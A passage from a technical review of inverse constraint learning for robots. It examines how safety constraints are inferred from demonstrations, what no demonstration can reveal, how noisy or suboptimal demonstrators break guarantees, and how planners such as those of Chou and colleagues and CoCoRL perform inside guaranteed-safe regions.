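The quadcopter's constraint again had three dimensions. The only test with a high-dimensional constraint used an arm with seven joints, where the obstacle was an ellipsoid in the space of joint angles. The researchers show slices in which their method made fewer errors than random choices, but they give no overall accuracy because seven dimensions are difficult to sample.

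An overall accuracy percentage would not have been very informative. The ellipsoid's half-widths are 90 and 150, presumably in degrees. If every joint can turn 180 degrees either way, the ellipsoid fills only about 0.2% of the space, so labeling everything safe would be about 99.8% accurate.

### Neural networks return one constraint

Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, use a neural network and accept that this gives up any guarantee of correctness. Their learner has a controller that heads for the goal without regard for safety, and demonstrations by an expert who departs from that controller's actions only to avoid danger. Building on Kim and colleagues' method, they train a network to give low scores to states the expert visited and high scores to states the learner's own policy visited. They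 treat every state scoring above a threshold as unsafe.

The learner then uses these labels to train a safety filter, a second network that changes the controller's commands as little as possible to keep the robot safe. To measure how much the learned labels matter, Yang and Sibai trained another filter on the true labels.

| Robot | Collisions, learned labels | Collisions, true labels |
|---|---|---|
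| Simple robot on a flat map | 0% | 0% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Car with a limited turning rate | 1.8% | 0.3% |
| Quadrotor with six state numbers | 17.1% | 1.5% |

The learned labels were as good as the true ones on the first two robots but much worse on the quadrotor, which had the most dimensions. Part of the problem was a shortcut that speeds up training by trying a coarse grid of commands. Without the shortcut, the quadrotor collided in 9.3% of runs. Two earlier methods for learning filters from demonstrations had collisions in 66% and 75% of runs.

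The results also depend heavily on the threshold, which Yang and Sibai set to 0.6 for two of the robots, 0.4 for the car and 0.3 for the pendulum. They recommend trying different values and keeping the one that works best on validation data. Doing this for a new robot requires someone who can recognize unsafe behavior before the learner can.

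## Which parts of a constraint can no demonstration reveal?

Some ambiguity comes from a shortage of data. In the speed-limit example, the learner couldn't classify speeds between 55 and 60, but a recording of a safe drive at 58 would have shown that speeds up to 58 are safe. Other ambiguity remains no matter how many demonstrations the learner gets.

If tasks can start anywhere, the points that stay ambiguous after every possible demonstration are all unsafe. Chou and colleagues point out that a demonstration can always prove a safe point safe by passing through it. Safe agents never visit an unsafe point, so the learner has to infer that it is unsafe from the more efficient alternatives that agents passed up.

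### The inside of an obstacle

If the learner assumes nothing about the obstacle's shape, it can prove a point unsafe only by finding a trajectory through that point that has a lower objective value than the demonstration and whose other points are all known to be safe. Since the points just before and after the unsafe point are safe, and the agent can move at most Δx per time step, the unsafe point must be within Δx of a safe one.

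In their 2018 learnability theorem, Chou and colleagues showed that every point the learner can prove unsafe lies in the outermost shell of the unsafe set, which has thickness Δx.

For example, suppose a robot must stay out of a round pond with a radius of 2 meters and moves at most 0.5 meters per step. The learner can prove at most the outer half meter of the pond unsafe, which is about 44% of its area. If the robot moves at most 0.1 meters per step, the share falls below 10%.

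In continuous time, the shell shrinks to the boundary, which has no area. A continuous path into the pond passes through infinitely many unsafe points, so the learner can't single out any one of them.

To reach the middle of the pond, the robot must first land in the outer ring, because no step is long enough to cross the ring. Suppose that only the ring is forbidden and there is a safe island in the middle. Every path from the shore to the island still breaks the rule, so agents who start and finish on shore behave as they would if the whole pond were forbidden. A demonstration that starts on the island would reveal it if it exists, but no demonstration can rule it out if it doesn't.

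This ambiguity is harmless for a robot that starts on shore and takes the same short steps, because it can't reach the middle without breaking the rule. It matters more for a robot with a longer stride, or for a drone that somebody could set down there.

The learner may not be able to prove even the whole shell unsafe. Chou and colleagues also prove that if only one sequence of controls takes the agent from its start to its goal in the available time, the demonstration doesn't show that anything is unsafe. A train on a single track could not have taken another route, so its trips prove only that the track is safe.

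### Straight edges and corners

The robot's objective also affects how much of the shell the learner can prove unsafe. Suppose the obstacle is a square with 4-meter sides, and the robot takes steps of at most 0.5 meters and minimizes path length. The shell covers 7 of the obstacle's 16 square meters.

A path can dip into the square obstacle at a single point, through the middle of one side, with the points before and after it both outside that side. Moving the dipped point to halfway between its neighbors gives a shorter path that is entirely safe. An optimal demonstration is no longer than this safe path, so the path with the dip can't be shorter than the demonstration. The learner therefore can't prove that the dipped point is unsafe.

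Demonstrations can reveal more at corners, because the points before and after can be on different sides of the square, and going around a corner is longer than cutting through it. But the unsafe point must then be within one step of both sides, so it is in one of four squares at the corners, each half a meter wide. Together these cover 1 square meter, or about 6% of the obstacle.

The same thing happened on the 5×5 grid, where three possible unsafe sets remained at the end. The U is a block of nine cells with the middle cell of its top row missing:

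| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |
| 2 | safe | unsafe | safe | unsafe | safe |
| 3 | safe | unsafe | ambiguous | unsafe | safe |
| 4 | safe | unsafe | ambiguous | unsafe | safe |
| 5 | safe | safe | safe | safe | safe |

The learner can prove that B4 is unsafe because B4 is at a corner. The path from A3 through B4 to C5 is 2.8 long, while the shortest allowed path is 3.4 long.

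C3 has only one safe neighbor, C2, so any path through C3 to another safe cell must also cross a different cell of the block. C4 has three safe neighbors, but they are in a straight row, so going through C4 never shortens a path between them. The direct path from C2 to C5 crosses both C3 and C4 and is much shorter than the way around, so the learner can infer that at least one of C3 and C4 is unsafe.

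Both cells are within one step of safe ground, so the cost sets the limit here, not the thickness of the shell. More recordings of agents taking the shortest route won't help, but recordings of a different task might. For example, if a robot had to get as close as possible to a window, a point just inside the wall could have a lower cost than the point where the robot stopped. Chou and colleagues suggest studying which costs reveal the most about a constraint.

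### What local optimality misses

In the earlier two-step example, a learner that assumes global optimality can prove about 3 square meters unsafe. A learner that assumes only local optimality can't prove any area unsafe, because a horizontal line of zero width through the robot's stopping point would also have blocked every small improvement. The first learner can rule out such a line as the whole explanation, because the robot could have stopped well below it at a lower cost.

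Chou and colleagues give a similar example, and another in which the two learners do equally well because the demonstrations pass on both sides of the obstacle. Suppose one demonstration touches the top of the obstacle at (0, 1) and another touches the bottom at (2, −1). Two separate thin lines could explain both demonstrations, but a single box has to contain the whole 2-by-2 square between those points.

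If the learner has every alternative with a lower objective value, assuming global optimality provably reveals at least as much of the unsafe set as assuming local optimality. Every globally optimal demonstration is also locally optimal, so it satisfies the KKT conditions too. The alternatives add further requirements, which can only remove constraints from the version space and enlarge the guaranteed regions.

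However, in the proof, both learners get the same demonstrations. A demonstration that is only locally optimal can sometimes reveal something that a globally optimal one would not. Suppose the forbidden numbers form a single interval from 4 to 9, and agents may pick either endpoint. An agent that wants a number as close to 5 as possible will pick 4 if it considers every option. This proves that the numbers between 4 and 6 are unsafe, but 7 remains ambiguous. An agent that starts from a high number and makes only small improvements will stop at 9, which reveals the other end of the interval. A global optimizer would reveal that end only in a different task, such as getting as close as possible to 8.

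The learner that assumes local optimality may also do better in practice because a sampler misses most of the alternatives with lower objective values, as it did in the bartender and quadrotor tests.

In an earlier quadrotor test, Chou and colleagues used only 500 sampled trajectories, although each flight had 25 time steps and four controls. When the dynamics allow little freedom, the region of trajectories with a lower objective value is thin, so hit-and-run sampling has to take tiny steps and its samples stay close together.

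### Limits that the demonstrator never reaches

A demonstration reveals little about a limit that didn't affect it. Suppose a road has a speed limit of 120 km/h, and all the recordings come from trucks that can't go faster than 90. The learner can certify speeds up to 90, but it can't determine whether the limit is 100 or 120, or whether there is one at all. More recordings of these trucks wouldn't narrow the possibilities, but one recording of a faster car would.

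The parts of a constraint that no demonstration can reveal therefore depend on who demonstrates and what tasks they perform. For example, the rack in the back half of the warehouse might be easy to detect once somebody has a job there.

### How assumptions about shape reach the interior

A learner that assumes the obstacle has a particular shape can prove that points far inside the shell are unsafe. In the example with the 4-meter square, the shortest paths reveal only points near the corners. But if the learner knows the obstacle is a single box, points just inside the four corners are enough to prove almost the whole square unsafe.

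Chou and colleagues prove a limit for this case too. Every path into the obstacle has at least one point in the shell, so a constraint that forbids the whole shell and allows all the demonstrations is consistent with the data. The learner can therefore prove an interior point unsafe only if every such constraint in its class also forbids that point.

A box that contains the whole shell of a square must also contain its middle. If the allowed shapes also include rings, the middle can stay ambiguous. The conclusion that the middle is unsafe therefore depends on the assumption about shape, and it is wrong if the obstacle is a wall around a safe courtyard.

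Even a correct assumption may not remove all the ambiguity. Chou (2022) notes this in *Safe End-to-end Learning-based Robot Autonomy via Integrated Perception, Planning, and Control* for the earlier test in which boxes described a U-shaped obstacle. The program returned a constraint that matched the U exactly, but some of the U remained ambiguous. Because of the U's shape and the limits on the robot's controls, more demonstrations could not have certified all of it as unsafe.

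### Unsafe points between the recorded ones

Real robots move continuously, so the theorem implies that a learner with no assumptions about shape cannot prove that any point beyond an obstacle's boundary is unsafe. Programs can prove more because they represent each trajectory as a list of points recorded at intervals. They can certify points deep inside an obstacle as unsafe, but they may also identify the wrong point as unsafe.

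Suppose a corridor is unsafe from 2.2 to 2.6 meters. Separate demonstrations show that positions 2, 3 and 5 are safe, and one demonstrator makes a long detour instead of walking through the corridor from 2 to 5. The learner represents the direct walk by the points 2, 3, 4 and 5. Because the demonstrator avoided that walk, the learner treats at least one of these points as unsafe. The other three are known to be safe, so it labels 4 unsafe. But position 4 is safe, and it is 1.4 meters from the nearest unsafe point.

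The learned unsafe region is then conservative only for a padded version of the true unsafe set, which also includes everything within a certain distance of it. For a learner that uses a grid, Chou and colleagues give this distance in three cases:

- It is zero if every cell is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, and each trajectory has a recorded point in every cell it crosses.
- It is R if only the second condition holds, where R is the radius of the smallest circle that contains a cell.
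- It is D + R if neither condition holds, where D is the greatest distance between two points on any one sampled stretch.

The padding for the cells should be 2R rather than R, because the learner may mark a whole cell as unsafe when the obstacle covers only a tiny corner of it. The opposite corner is one diameter of the circle away.

In the experiment with the simulated car, D was 7.85 and R was 0.35, which gives the bound of 8.2 units mentioned earlier. The 2018 version of the bound was even looser, at least 14.1 units, because it multiplied the car's highest speed by the duration of the longest sampled stretch. Almost all of the 8.2 comes from D, so recording a point in every cell would reduce the padding to 0.7 units, even with the corrected formula.

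More demonstrations can also remove some of these errors. If a later demonstration passes through a cell that the program marked as unsafe, Chou and colleagues drop the sampled trajectory that led to the mistake.

When the learner assumes a shape, the guaranteed-safe region can also be wrong, and that mistake is more dangerous. Chou and colleagues state that only the guaranteed-unsafe region needs padding in this case and that the guaranteed-safe region remains correct, but the corridor example is a counterexample. A learner that assumes a single unsafe interval will conclude that the interval contains 4 and lies between 3 and 5, so it will certify the unsafe position 2.4 as safe.

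The proof requires at least one recorded point on each alternative with a lower objective value to be truly unsafe, but in this example none of them is. A demonstration through 4 would expose the error, because no interval would fit the data. Recording the direct walk every 10 centimeters would prevent the error, because some recorded points would fall inside the unsafe stretch.

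## What happens when the demonstrator errs or has uncertain goals?

If the demonstrator errs, a single false inference can remove the true constraint from the version space, and the guarantees no longer hold. This happens whenever the learner labels an alternative unsafe although every point on it is safe. The learner then keeps only constraints that make at least one of those points unsafe, so it discards the true constraint, and correct evidence that arrives later can't restore it.

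False labels are likely with human demonstrators, who rarely find the best route. Suppose a solver gets 500 sampled alternatives, all labeled unsafe. If each label independently has a 99% chance of being right, there is less than a 1% chance that all 500 are right. Even at 99.9% per label, the chance that all are right is about 61%.

### Visible and silent failures

Suppose an obstacle on a line is a single interval from 2 to 3. Demonstrations show that positions 0, 5 and 10 are safe. One demonstrator avoided position 7 for no good reason, so the learner wrongly infers that 7 is unsafe. Every interval that contains 7 but not 5 or 10 lies between 5 and 10, so the learner certifies 2.5 as safe, although it is in the middle of the obstacle, and nothing in the data reveals the mistake.

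Suppose the learner also infers, correctly, that 2.5 is unsafe. No interval can contain both 2.5 and 7 without containing 5, so the version space is empty. This failure is much less dangerous because the program can report that no constraint fits.

Errors are harder to detect if the constraint class is broad. On a grid with no assumptions about shape, the version space becomes empty only if demonstrations have visited every cell of a supposedly unsafe path. A narrow class exposes more errors, but an empty version space doesn't show whether the class or a label is wrong. A program that adds another box whenever nothing fits would accept two intervals here, one around 2.5 and one around 7, and so attribute the pointless detour to an obstacle that doesn't exist.

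### Allowing for a known amount of waste

The simplest way to allow for error is to assume that the demonstrator's cost exceeds the lowest possible safe cost by at most a fraction δ. If a demonstration costs 100 and δ is 0.1, the cheapest safe trajectory costs at least 100/1.1, or about 90.9, so any trajectory that costs less must be unsafe. A trajectory that costs 95 may be unsafe, or it may be a safe one that the demonstrator overlooked.

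The guarantee still holds after this repair, as long as δ is large enough. If the demonstrator's cost was 25% above the optimum and δ is too small to allow for that, the learner will wrongly label the best safe trajectory, which costs 80, as unsafe.

A larger δ reduces coverage. In the earlier two-step example, the robot's path had a cost of 4, and the learner could certify a disc of about 3.1 square meters as unsafe. With δ = 0.1, the cutoff falls to 3.64 and the disc shrinks to 2.6 square meters. With δ = 0.5, the disc shrinks to about 1 square meter. With δ = 1, the cutoff is 2, which is the cost of the straight path, and the learner can't certify anything as unsafe.

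The bound also makes short detours less useful as evidence. The demonstrator may have wasted all 9 units on one short stretch, which cost 20 when a safe alternative would have cost 11. If the learner applied the cutoff to that stretch alone, it would label any alternative costing less than 18.2 (20 divided by 1.1) unsafe, including the safe one. It must apply the cutoff to the whole trip, so a change counts as evidence only if it saves more than about 9.1 units. Changing a stretch that costs less than that can't save enough, even though short stretches are the best evidence of exactly which point is unsafe.

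For human demonstrators, δ is usually a guess. The later paper *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) still assumes that every demonstration is safe and that its suboptimality is at most δ.

### Dropping labels that conflict

When no constraint fits all the labels, the learner can ignore some of them. Chou and colleagues do this by giving each unsafe trajectory a 0-or-1 slack variable. Setting it to 0 removes the requirement that the trajectory contain an unsafe point. The solver then looks for a constraint that fits while dropping as few of these requirements as possible.

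The guarantee no longer holds once slack variables let the program drop labels. Suppose the learner in the interval example has two false labels, at 7 and 8, and one correct label, at 2.5. It can restore consistency by dropping either the correct label or both false ones. The program drops as few labels as possible, so it drops the correct one and wrongly certifies 2.5 as safe. Without slack variables, the program would have been infeasible, which would have revealed the conflict. Slack variables also don't correct false labels that are consistent with the other data.

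A more cautious version would keep every constraint that fits all but at most k of the labels, where k is at least the number of false labels, so the true constraint would always remain. With k = 2, the version space in the example includes intervals around 2.5 as well as intervals around 7 and 8, so 2.5 is ambiguous again. But the learner can no longer certify any point as unsafe, and the designer has to know k.

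### What happened with human demonstrations

In 2018, Chou and colleagues recorded human demonstrations of steering around a box and between trees in a driving simulator. The learner treated any alternative that cost less than 90% of the demonstration's cost as certainly unsafe, which corresponds to a δ of about 0.11. Between 90% and 100%, the assumed probability of being unsafe fell steadily from 1 to 0. For example, if the demonstration cost 100, an alternative that cost 95 had a 50% chance of being unsafe.

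The program then gave each cell a number between 0 and 1, and required the numbers along each alternative to add up to at least that alternative's probability. This lets the learner use weak evidence without treating it as certain, but the resulting map has no guarantee.

The map's error was the highest in any of the paper's experiments, which the researchers expected because some labels could be wrong. They also calculated a guaranteed-unsafe region but claimed only that it lay inside a padded version of the true unsafe set. The 2018 formula makes this padding at least 19.1 units, so the region could include a lot of safe ground without violating the claim. Even this weak bound holds only if every sampled alternative is truly unsafe, which the 90% cutoff can't ensure for a human driver.

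The 2019 virtual-reality test of a robot arm used the same 90% cutoff, together with slack variables. The learner wrongly inferred a limit on the free rotation angle, which Chou and colleagues attribute to their imperfect knowledge of δ and the gaps between recorded points. Even with all five human demonstrations, the learner matched the true unsafe set less exactly than it did with computer-generated ones.

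The guaranteed-safe region, by contrast, stayed inside the true safe set. The safe set was a box, and if any box fits the data, the smallest box around the demonstrated points does too, because shrinking the safe set can't make an unsafe trajectory safe. The guaranteed-safe region is therefore that smallest box, whichever trajectories the learner labels unsafe. False labels can only make the guaranteed-unsafe region too large. When the obstacle is the box, as in the interval example, false labels can make both regions wrong.

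### Penalties on KKT violations

A bound on cost doesn't translate easily into the KKT conditions. Suppose a task costs 100 + (x − 10)², there is no limit near 10, and a person stops at 9. Stopping there costs 101, which is 1% more than the optimum. A learner that compares costs with δ = 0.01 infers nothing, because no alternative costs less than 100. But the stationarity condition gives λ = 2, so a learner that uses the KKT conditions concludes that there is a limit at 9 and certifies everything above it as unsafe, including 10.

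In their 2020 paper, Chou and colleagues handle imperfect demonstrations by relaxing two of the four conditions. The trajectory must still satisfy the constraint, and the multipliers must still be nonnegative, but the program now allows violations of stationarity and complementary slackness and minimizes their total penalty. This gives an answer when no θ satisfies the conditions exactly, but it doesn't help in the example, because θ = 9 does satisfy them exactly.

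The researchers say that a guarantee is hard to establish for this version because the relationship between excess cost and KKT violation is generally unknown. They say the learned regions still tend to be conservative in practice, citing the bartender test, a single task in which the correct constraint class was supplied in advance.

Measurement noise can cause a more dangerous error. Suppose an agent wants to reach 10 but must stop at 6. It stops there twice, and a noisy sensor records 5.9 and 6.1. The first recording is optimal only if the limit θ is 5.9, but the second is safe only if θ is at least 6.1, so the exact version space is empty. The version with penalties returns 6.1, which is past the true limit. More recordings tend to make this worse, because the largest error usually grows with the sample size.

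*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* studies noise in the opposite problem, where the learner knows the constraints but not the cost. With normally distributed noise, a recorded point has zero probability of lying exactly on a limit. Complementary slackness then sets every multiplier to zero, so the learner interprets the behavior as if there were no limits. The paper replaces the limits with penalties for exceeding them, and proves that this doesn't change the estimated cost when the demonstrations are optimal. With noisy demonstrations, the method outperformed the usual relaxation on three simulated systems. It estimates only the cost, so it doesn't provide guaranteed regions for an unknown constraint.

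Recent work on constraint learning hasn't solved the problem either. Zhang and colleagues still choose the θ with the smallest stationarity violation, and *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* assumes that every demonstration is locally optimal.

### When the cost is uncertain

A demonstrator may also make no errors but pursue a goal that the learner has misunderstood. If the learner can list the possible cost functions, it can keep the guarantee by retaining every combination of cost function and constraint that fits the demonstrations.

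In the earlier example, an agent minimized (x − 10)² and stopped at 6, which showed that the limit was exactly 6. Now suppose its target is an unknown number t, so its cost is (x − t)². Stationarity gives

λ = 2(t − 6).

If t may be anything from 7 to 12, λ is between 2 and 12. Since λ is never zero, the limit must be active, and θ is still exactly 6. The learner can work this out without knowing exactly what the agent wanted, because every possible value of t is above 6.

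If t may also be 6, the agent may have just reached its target. In that case λ is 0 and θ can be any number from 6 upward. Numbers up to 6 are still guaranteed safe, but nothing is guaranteed unsafe. One possible target out of infinitely many is enough to cause this, because a version space includes every explanation that fits, however unlikely. A probabilistic learner that considered all targets from 6 to 12 equally likely would still be almost certain that the limit is 6.

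Evidence about the goal can restore the inference. If the same agent, with the same target, picks 9 where we know the rule does not apply, t must be 9 and θ must again be 6.

Chou and colleagues add the unknown cost weights to their mixed-integer program, which stays linear if the cost is a weighted sum. The program marks a point as guaranteed safe or guaranteed unsafe only if that classification holds for every possible set of weights. Uncertainty about the cost can therefore only shrink the guaranteed regions, provided the true cost is among the possibilities. In their quadrotor test, all six true weights were 1, and the learner was given only the range 0.01 to 3 for each.

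The number of unknown weights matters less than the behavior they allow. Chou and colleagues showed this with two demonstrations that passed on either side of a box. With a known cost, these were enough to recover the box completely. They then tried two kinds of uncertainty:

- Two unknown weights, each between −5 and 5, on the squared horizontal and vertical step lengths.
- Twenty unknown weights, each between 0.001 and 5, on even powers of the horizontal and vertical step lengths, from the 2nd to the 20th.

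With two weights, the learner could not certify any area as safe or unsafe. Negative weights mean the demonstrator might have wanted the longest path, in which case the demonstrations would be locally optimal even without the box. With 20 weights, the learner still recovered the whole box, because every possible cost penalized longer steps.

Chou and colleagues attribute the first result to the negative weights, but ruling those out wouldn't have been enough. The range also includes zero, and if both weights are zero, every path is optimal. Operations researchers exclude the same trivial answer when they infer prices. A designer who allows only nonnegative weights therefore also has to require at least one to be positive.

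Similarly, a learner that compares costs can be certain that an alternative is unsafe only if it is better than the demonstration under every cost the demonstrator might have. In the earlier example of the driver who chose a 20 km motorway over a 12 km village road, suppose the motorway takes 15 minutes and the village road 25. If the driver might care about either distance or time, the learner can't conclude that the village road is closed, because the motorway is faster. But if there is also a 10 km road that takes 12 minutes, something on it must be forbidden, because it is both shorter and faster than the motorway.

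### Why hulls tolerate inefficient demonstrators

Lindner and colleagues' convex hull of safe policies doesn't need δ, slack variables or a list of possible costs, because the learner infers nothing from the roads a driver ignored.

The demonstrator's optimality affects only how well the hull serves future tasks. Lindner and colleagues extend their convergence theorem to imperfect demonstrators, who may choose any safe policy but are exponentially more likely to choose one with a higher reward. Their formula for the number of demonstrations required, which the safety theorem doesn't use, can't be right in general. The number approaches zero as the preference for higher reward does, even though demonstrators who pick safe policies at random are unlikely to pick the best ones.

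Unsafe demonstrations can still make a hull wrong, as the reckless driver example showed. A hull therefore suits recordings of nervous learner drivers with an instructor beside them, who may be slow and indecisive but seldom break the rules. When the demonstrator is a route-planning program with a known objective, the alternatives that beat its chosen route on that objective are better evidence.

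## How well do planners perform inside the guaranteed-safe region?

A planner that stays inside the guaranteed-safe region won't break the unknown constraint if the learner's assumptions are true. But it may have to take a long detour, and sometimes it finds no plan.

### Extracting the region first, or testing points during the search

One way to plan is to extract the region in advance and give it to the planner, for example as a list of boxes. Checking a point then takes only a few comparisons, so an ordinary planner can run at its normal speed. But the boxes may cover only part of the region, and the planner can't use a safe passage they miss.

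Alternatively, the planner can run the infeasibility test on each point it considers. This gives it access to the whole region, but every check requires solving an optimization problem.

Chou and colleagues used both approaches in their 2020 work on the KKT conditions. For a robot arm keeping a heavy object away from glassware, they used STOMP, a planner that repeatedly tries random variations of a trajectory and moves toward the better ones. They replaced its collision checker with the infeasibility test. One plan took 2 minutes and another took 6. Each test took 0.073 seconds on average, so if the tests ran one after another, there was time for at most about 1,600 in the first search and 4,900 in the second. They note that the solver could run faster by starting from its previous answer, because STOMP tends to try points near earlier ones.

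Each test took 16.4 seconds for the bartender, so 1,600 tests would take more than seven hours. Chou and colleagues therefore extracted boxes first for both the bartender and the quadrotor, then used the boxes to plan new trajectories.

In both arm tests, the guaranteed-safe region matched the true safe set completely, so keeping the planner inside it ruled out no safe paths. These tests show that planning with a learned region is practical, but they don't cover cases where much of the space is still ambiguous.

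### CoCoRL on grids

Lindner and colleagues tested how well planners perform as the guaranteed-safe region grows, going from a few demonstrations to many. CoCoRL's region is a hull of safe policies, so the planner searches the hull for the policy with the highest reward.

Their first tests used 10×10 grids with 20 goal cells, which earned a reward, and 10 limited cells, which the agent could visit only so often. During training, the agent made a random move instead of its intended one in a fifth of the steps. The researchers repeated each test with 100 random seeds, in three settings:

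- the same grid and the same kind of rewards as in the demonstrations;
- the same grid with new goals;
- a grid with the same layout but no random moves.

CoCoRL's policies were safe in all three settings. With more demonstrations, their return (total reward) approached that of the best safe policy.

The researchers compared CoCoRL with three versions of inverse reinforcement learning. The first inferred a separate reward for each demonstrator and averaged them. The second inferred each demonstrator's reward and a penalty shared by all of them. The third was given the rewards and inferred only the penalty. The paper reports that none of them learned safe policies, but an appendix shows that in the first setting two of them became safe with enough demonstrations, though they earned less reward than they could have. The version that was given the rewards earned high rewards but stayed unsafe.

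A much simpler method did as well as CoCoRL in the first two settings. It stored the demonstrators' exact policies and used whichever earned the most on the new task. This is expected, because a linear reward always has a best point at a corner of the hull, and every corner is one of the demonstrators' policies. So as long as the environment doesn't change, planning inside the hull can't beat the best demonstrator.

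The list failed when the random moves stopped, because the same intended moves now led the agent to different cells. It visited some of the cells with visit limits too often. CoCoRL planned again for the new grid and stayed safe.

This change was in the easier direction, though, because an agent on a grid without random moves can choose to move randomly a fifth of the time, and so visit every cell exactly as often as a demonstrator did. The reverse change could leave no achievable policy in the hull, because an agent can't avoid random moves that the grid imposes.

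### CoCoRL at an intersection

The other tests used a driving simulator with a four-way intersection. The demonstrators were computer-generated drivers with different destinations and different preferences about speed and heading. Lindner and colleagues again used three settings, with five random seeds each:

- the same tasks as in the demonstrations;
- going straight, after demonstrations of left and right turns only;
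- driving among aggressive drivers, after demonstrations among defensive ones.

Every policy the planner found inside the hull was safe, and with about 200 demonstrations CoCoRL earned a high return. The policies from inverse reinforcement learning earned a decent return but were often unsafe. They usually avoided crashes, since crashing also lowers the reward, but ignored speed limits and safe distances when obeying them would have lowered the reward. They broke the limits much more often on the new task, probably because the penalty was no longer the right size for the new reward.

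Reusing a policy from the list of demonstrators' policies worked better than CoCoRL on familiar tasks, because it didn't require searching for a policy. It worked much worse for going straight, which no demonstrator had done, and was unsafe among aggressive drivers. The results in these two settings are the best evidence that planning inside a hull is more useful than copying.

"Safe" had a loose meaning in these tests. Besides the allowances for speeding and collisions mentioned earlier, a car could still count as safe if it was too close to another in up to 20% of steps and off the road in up to 10%. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, warns that approximations and sampling errors can lead a solver to exceed even limits on averages. The hull theorem guarantees safety only for policies inside the hull, so a designer should check that the solver's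 policy is there.

With few demonstrations, the planner sometimes found no policy in the hull. It tried random controllers and ranked them first by how many limits they broke, then by how badly they broke them, and finally by reward. This search can easily miss a small hull, so failing to find a policy doesn't prove that none exists.

When this happened, the car stood still before the intersection and earned a return of zero. CoCoRL's low violation rates therefore include cases where the car didn't complete the task. Standing still isn't guaranteed to be safe either. Even if the car never speeds or gets too close to another, its policy may lie outside the hull, as the policy at (0.5, 0.5) did in the earlier example. The researchers knew from the simulator that waiting before the intersection was safe, but stopping in the middle of a motorway would not be. A designer has to find a safe fallback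 for each setting, because the learned region may not contain one.

### When no plan fits

Suppose a robot has seen demonstrations in a kitchen and in a hallway, but none that go through the door between them. Both rooms may be guaranteed safe, but if some constraint that fits the data blocks the doorway, the robot can't plan a guaranteed-safe trip from one to the other. A single demonstration through the door would help, but more demonstrations inside the two rooms might not.

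In their 2020 paper, which extracted the whole version space, Chou and colleagues argue that this problem is typical. They write that the guaranteed-safe region "can be tiny or disconnected", and that in most realistic settings no plan can satisfy every possible constraint. They give the example of a robot arm in a cluttered home, where the learner can't certify a path among the many obstacles unless the demonstrations touch each one.

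This is a serious objection to planning only inside the region, since a guarantee is of little use if the robot can't move. It doesn't make the region wrong, and it applies less to narrow constraint classes and repetitive tasks; the bartender, for example, needed only five demonstrations.

The robot could ask for another demonstration, as the method in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* does. But that method chooses tasks to find where obstacles end, not to show that the particular doorway a planner needs is safe.

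Chou and colleagues' KKT paper suggests another fallback. If no path stays inside the guaranteed-safe region, the planner can at least avoid the guaranteed-unsafe region. The resulting plan is "not definitely unsafe", a much weaker guarantee. With one demonstration and a broad constraint class, almost any plan might meet that standard.

### Planning with the probability that a path is safe

Chou and colleagues address this by letting the robot enter ambiguous regions when the risk seems worth it. As in the earlier example with two rectangles, they treat every constraint in the version space as equally likely, so a plan's probability of being safe is the share of the version space that allows the whole plan.

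The planner can look for the plan with the best objective value among those that are safe with probability at least 1 − ε. With ε = 0, the plan has to satisfy essentially every constraint that fits the demonstrations, which is the same as guaranteed-safe planning. A larger ε allows the planner to choose from more plans.

It can also minimize the plan's cost divided by its probability of being safe. Suppose a guaranteed-safe detour costs 10, and a shortcut costs 4 and has a 75% chance of being open. The ratios are 10 for the detour and about 5.3 for the shortcut, so the planner tries the shortcut. If the robot can see that it is blocked after spending 1.5, and spends another 1.5 going back, the average cost is

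0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × (3 + 10) = 6.25.

The exact probability that a path is safe is usually too hard to calculate. Chou and colleagues have the planner choose a few boxes of θ values inside the version space, and a path that every θ in those boxes allows. The boxes can't overlap, so their total volume gives a probability that the path is safe. Other θ values may allow the path too, so this estimate never exceeds the true probability under the assumed probabilities for θ, but it may be low enough that the planner rejects a good path.

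As the robot moves, it uses sensor data to rule out more constraints, and it switches to a new plan when it finds that the old one is blocked or too inefficient. It can calculate many of these backup plans before it starts.

The demonstrations don't prove that all constraints are equally likely, so treating them that way is an assumption. The researchers also tried giving larger obstacles more weight, which made the plans more cautious. Such weighting is one way to supply the ranking that Scobee and Sastry found missing from Chou's first method, but the designer still has to choose the weights.

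### A quadrotor in a maze

Chou and colleagues compared three planners in a simulated maze. Five demonstrations had shown that the maze contained five unknown obstacles but gave little information about their size, which left 30 unknown numbers. The quadrotor had to fly from one end of the maze to the other with as little control effort as possible, and it could see 2 meters ahead with a laser scanner.

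The guaranteed-safe planner avoided every place where an obstacle might be. It never had to change its plan, and its flight always cost 6.29.

The planner that weighed risk had an average cost of 1.28, with a standard deviation of 0.27. It flew over one group of possible obstacles and cut through an area that another obstacle was unlikely to reach. It had four backup plans in case the passage was partly or completely blocked.

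An optimistic planner, which assumed unknown space was free, averaged 5.51 (standard deviation 1.65). It kept exploring a passage between two known obstacles, although a demonstration suggested it was probably a dead end.

The guaranteed-safe flight had almost five times the cost of the risk-weighing planner's flight, and a higher cost than the average flight of a planner that kept running into dead ends. But this result comes from one maze, and the researchers drew the true obstacles from the same probabilities that the risk-weighing planner used. That planner's advantage would probably be smaller if those probabilities were wrong.

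The planner that could route through possibly unsafe points gave up the guarantee that its route was open. It relied on the quadrotor's scanner and brakes to keep it safe if the route was blocked. Chou and colleagues required the quadrotor to have a clear view of any possibly unsafe point before reaching it. Two time steps before such a point, it also had to have a braking path that avoided every possible obstacle. This protection fails if the scanner misses a glass wall, whereas the guaranteed-safe planner doesn't use the scanner at all. The braking paths also came from a simplified model of the quadrotor's motion, so they don't prove that the real machine could stop in time.

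### An uncertain payload

In another test, the quadrotor carried a load of unknown weight past an obstacle of unknown width. The load's weight limited how hard the quadrotor could use its controls. From one demonstration, the learner inferred that a squared control effort of up to 97.85 was safe and that the true limit was between 97.85 and 100.

The quadrotor had 30 time steps to reach its goal. No plan could reach it in that time while satisfying every constraint that fit the data, so a guaranteed-safe planner would have returned no plan.

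Chou and colleagues compared three planners that were willing to try:

- Their own planner chose the path with the highest probability of being safe. It flew over every possible obstacle, at the risk of exceeding the control limit.
- The "scenario approach" drew possible constraints at random and tried to satisfy them all, adding more until no plan worked. It then used the last plan that had worked.
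- An optimistic planner avoided only the guaranteed-unsafe region, plus a small buffer around it.

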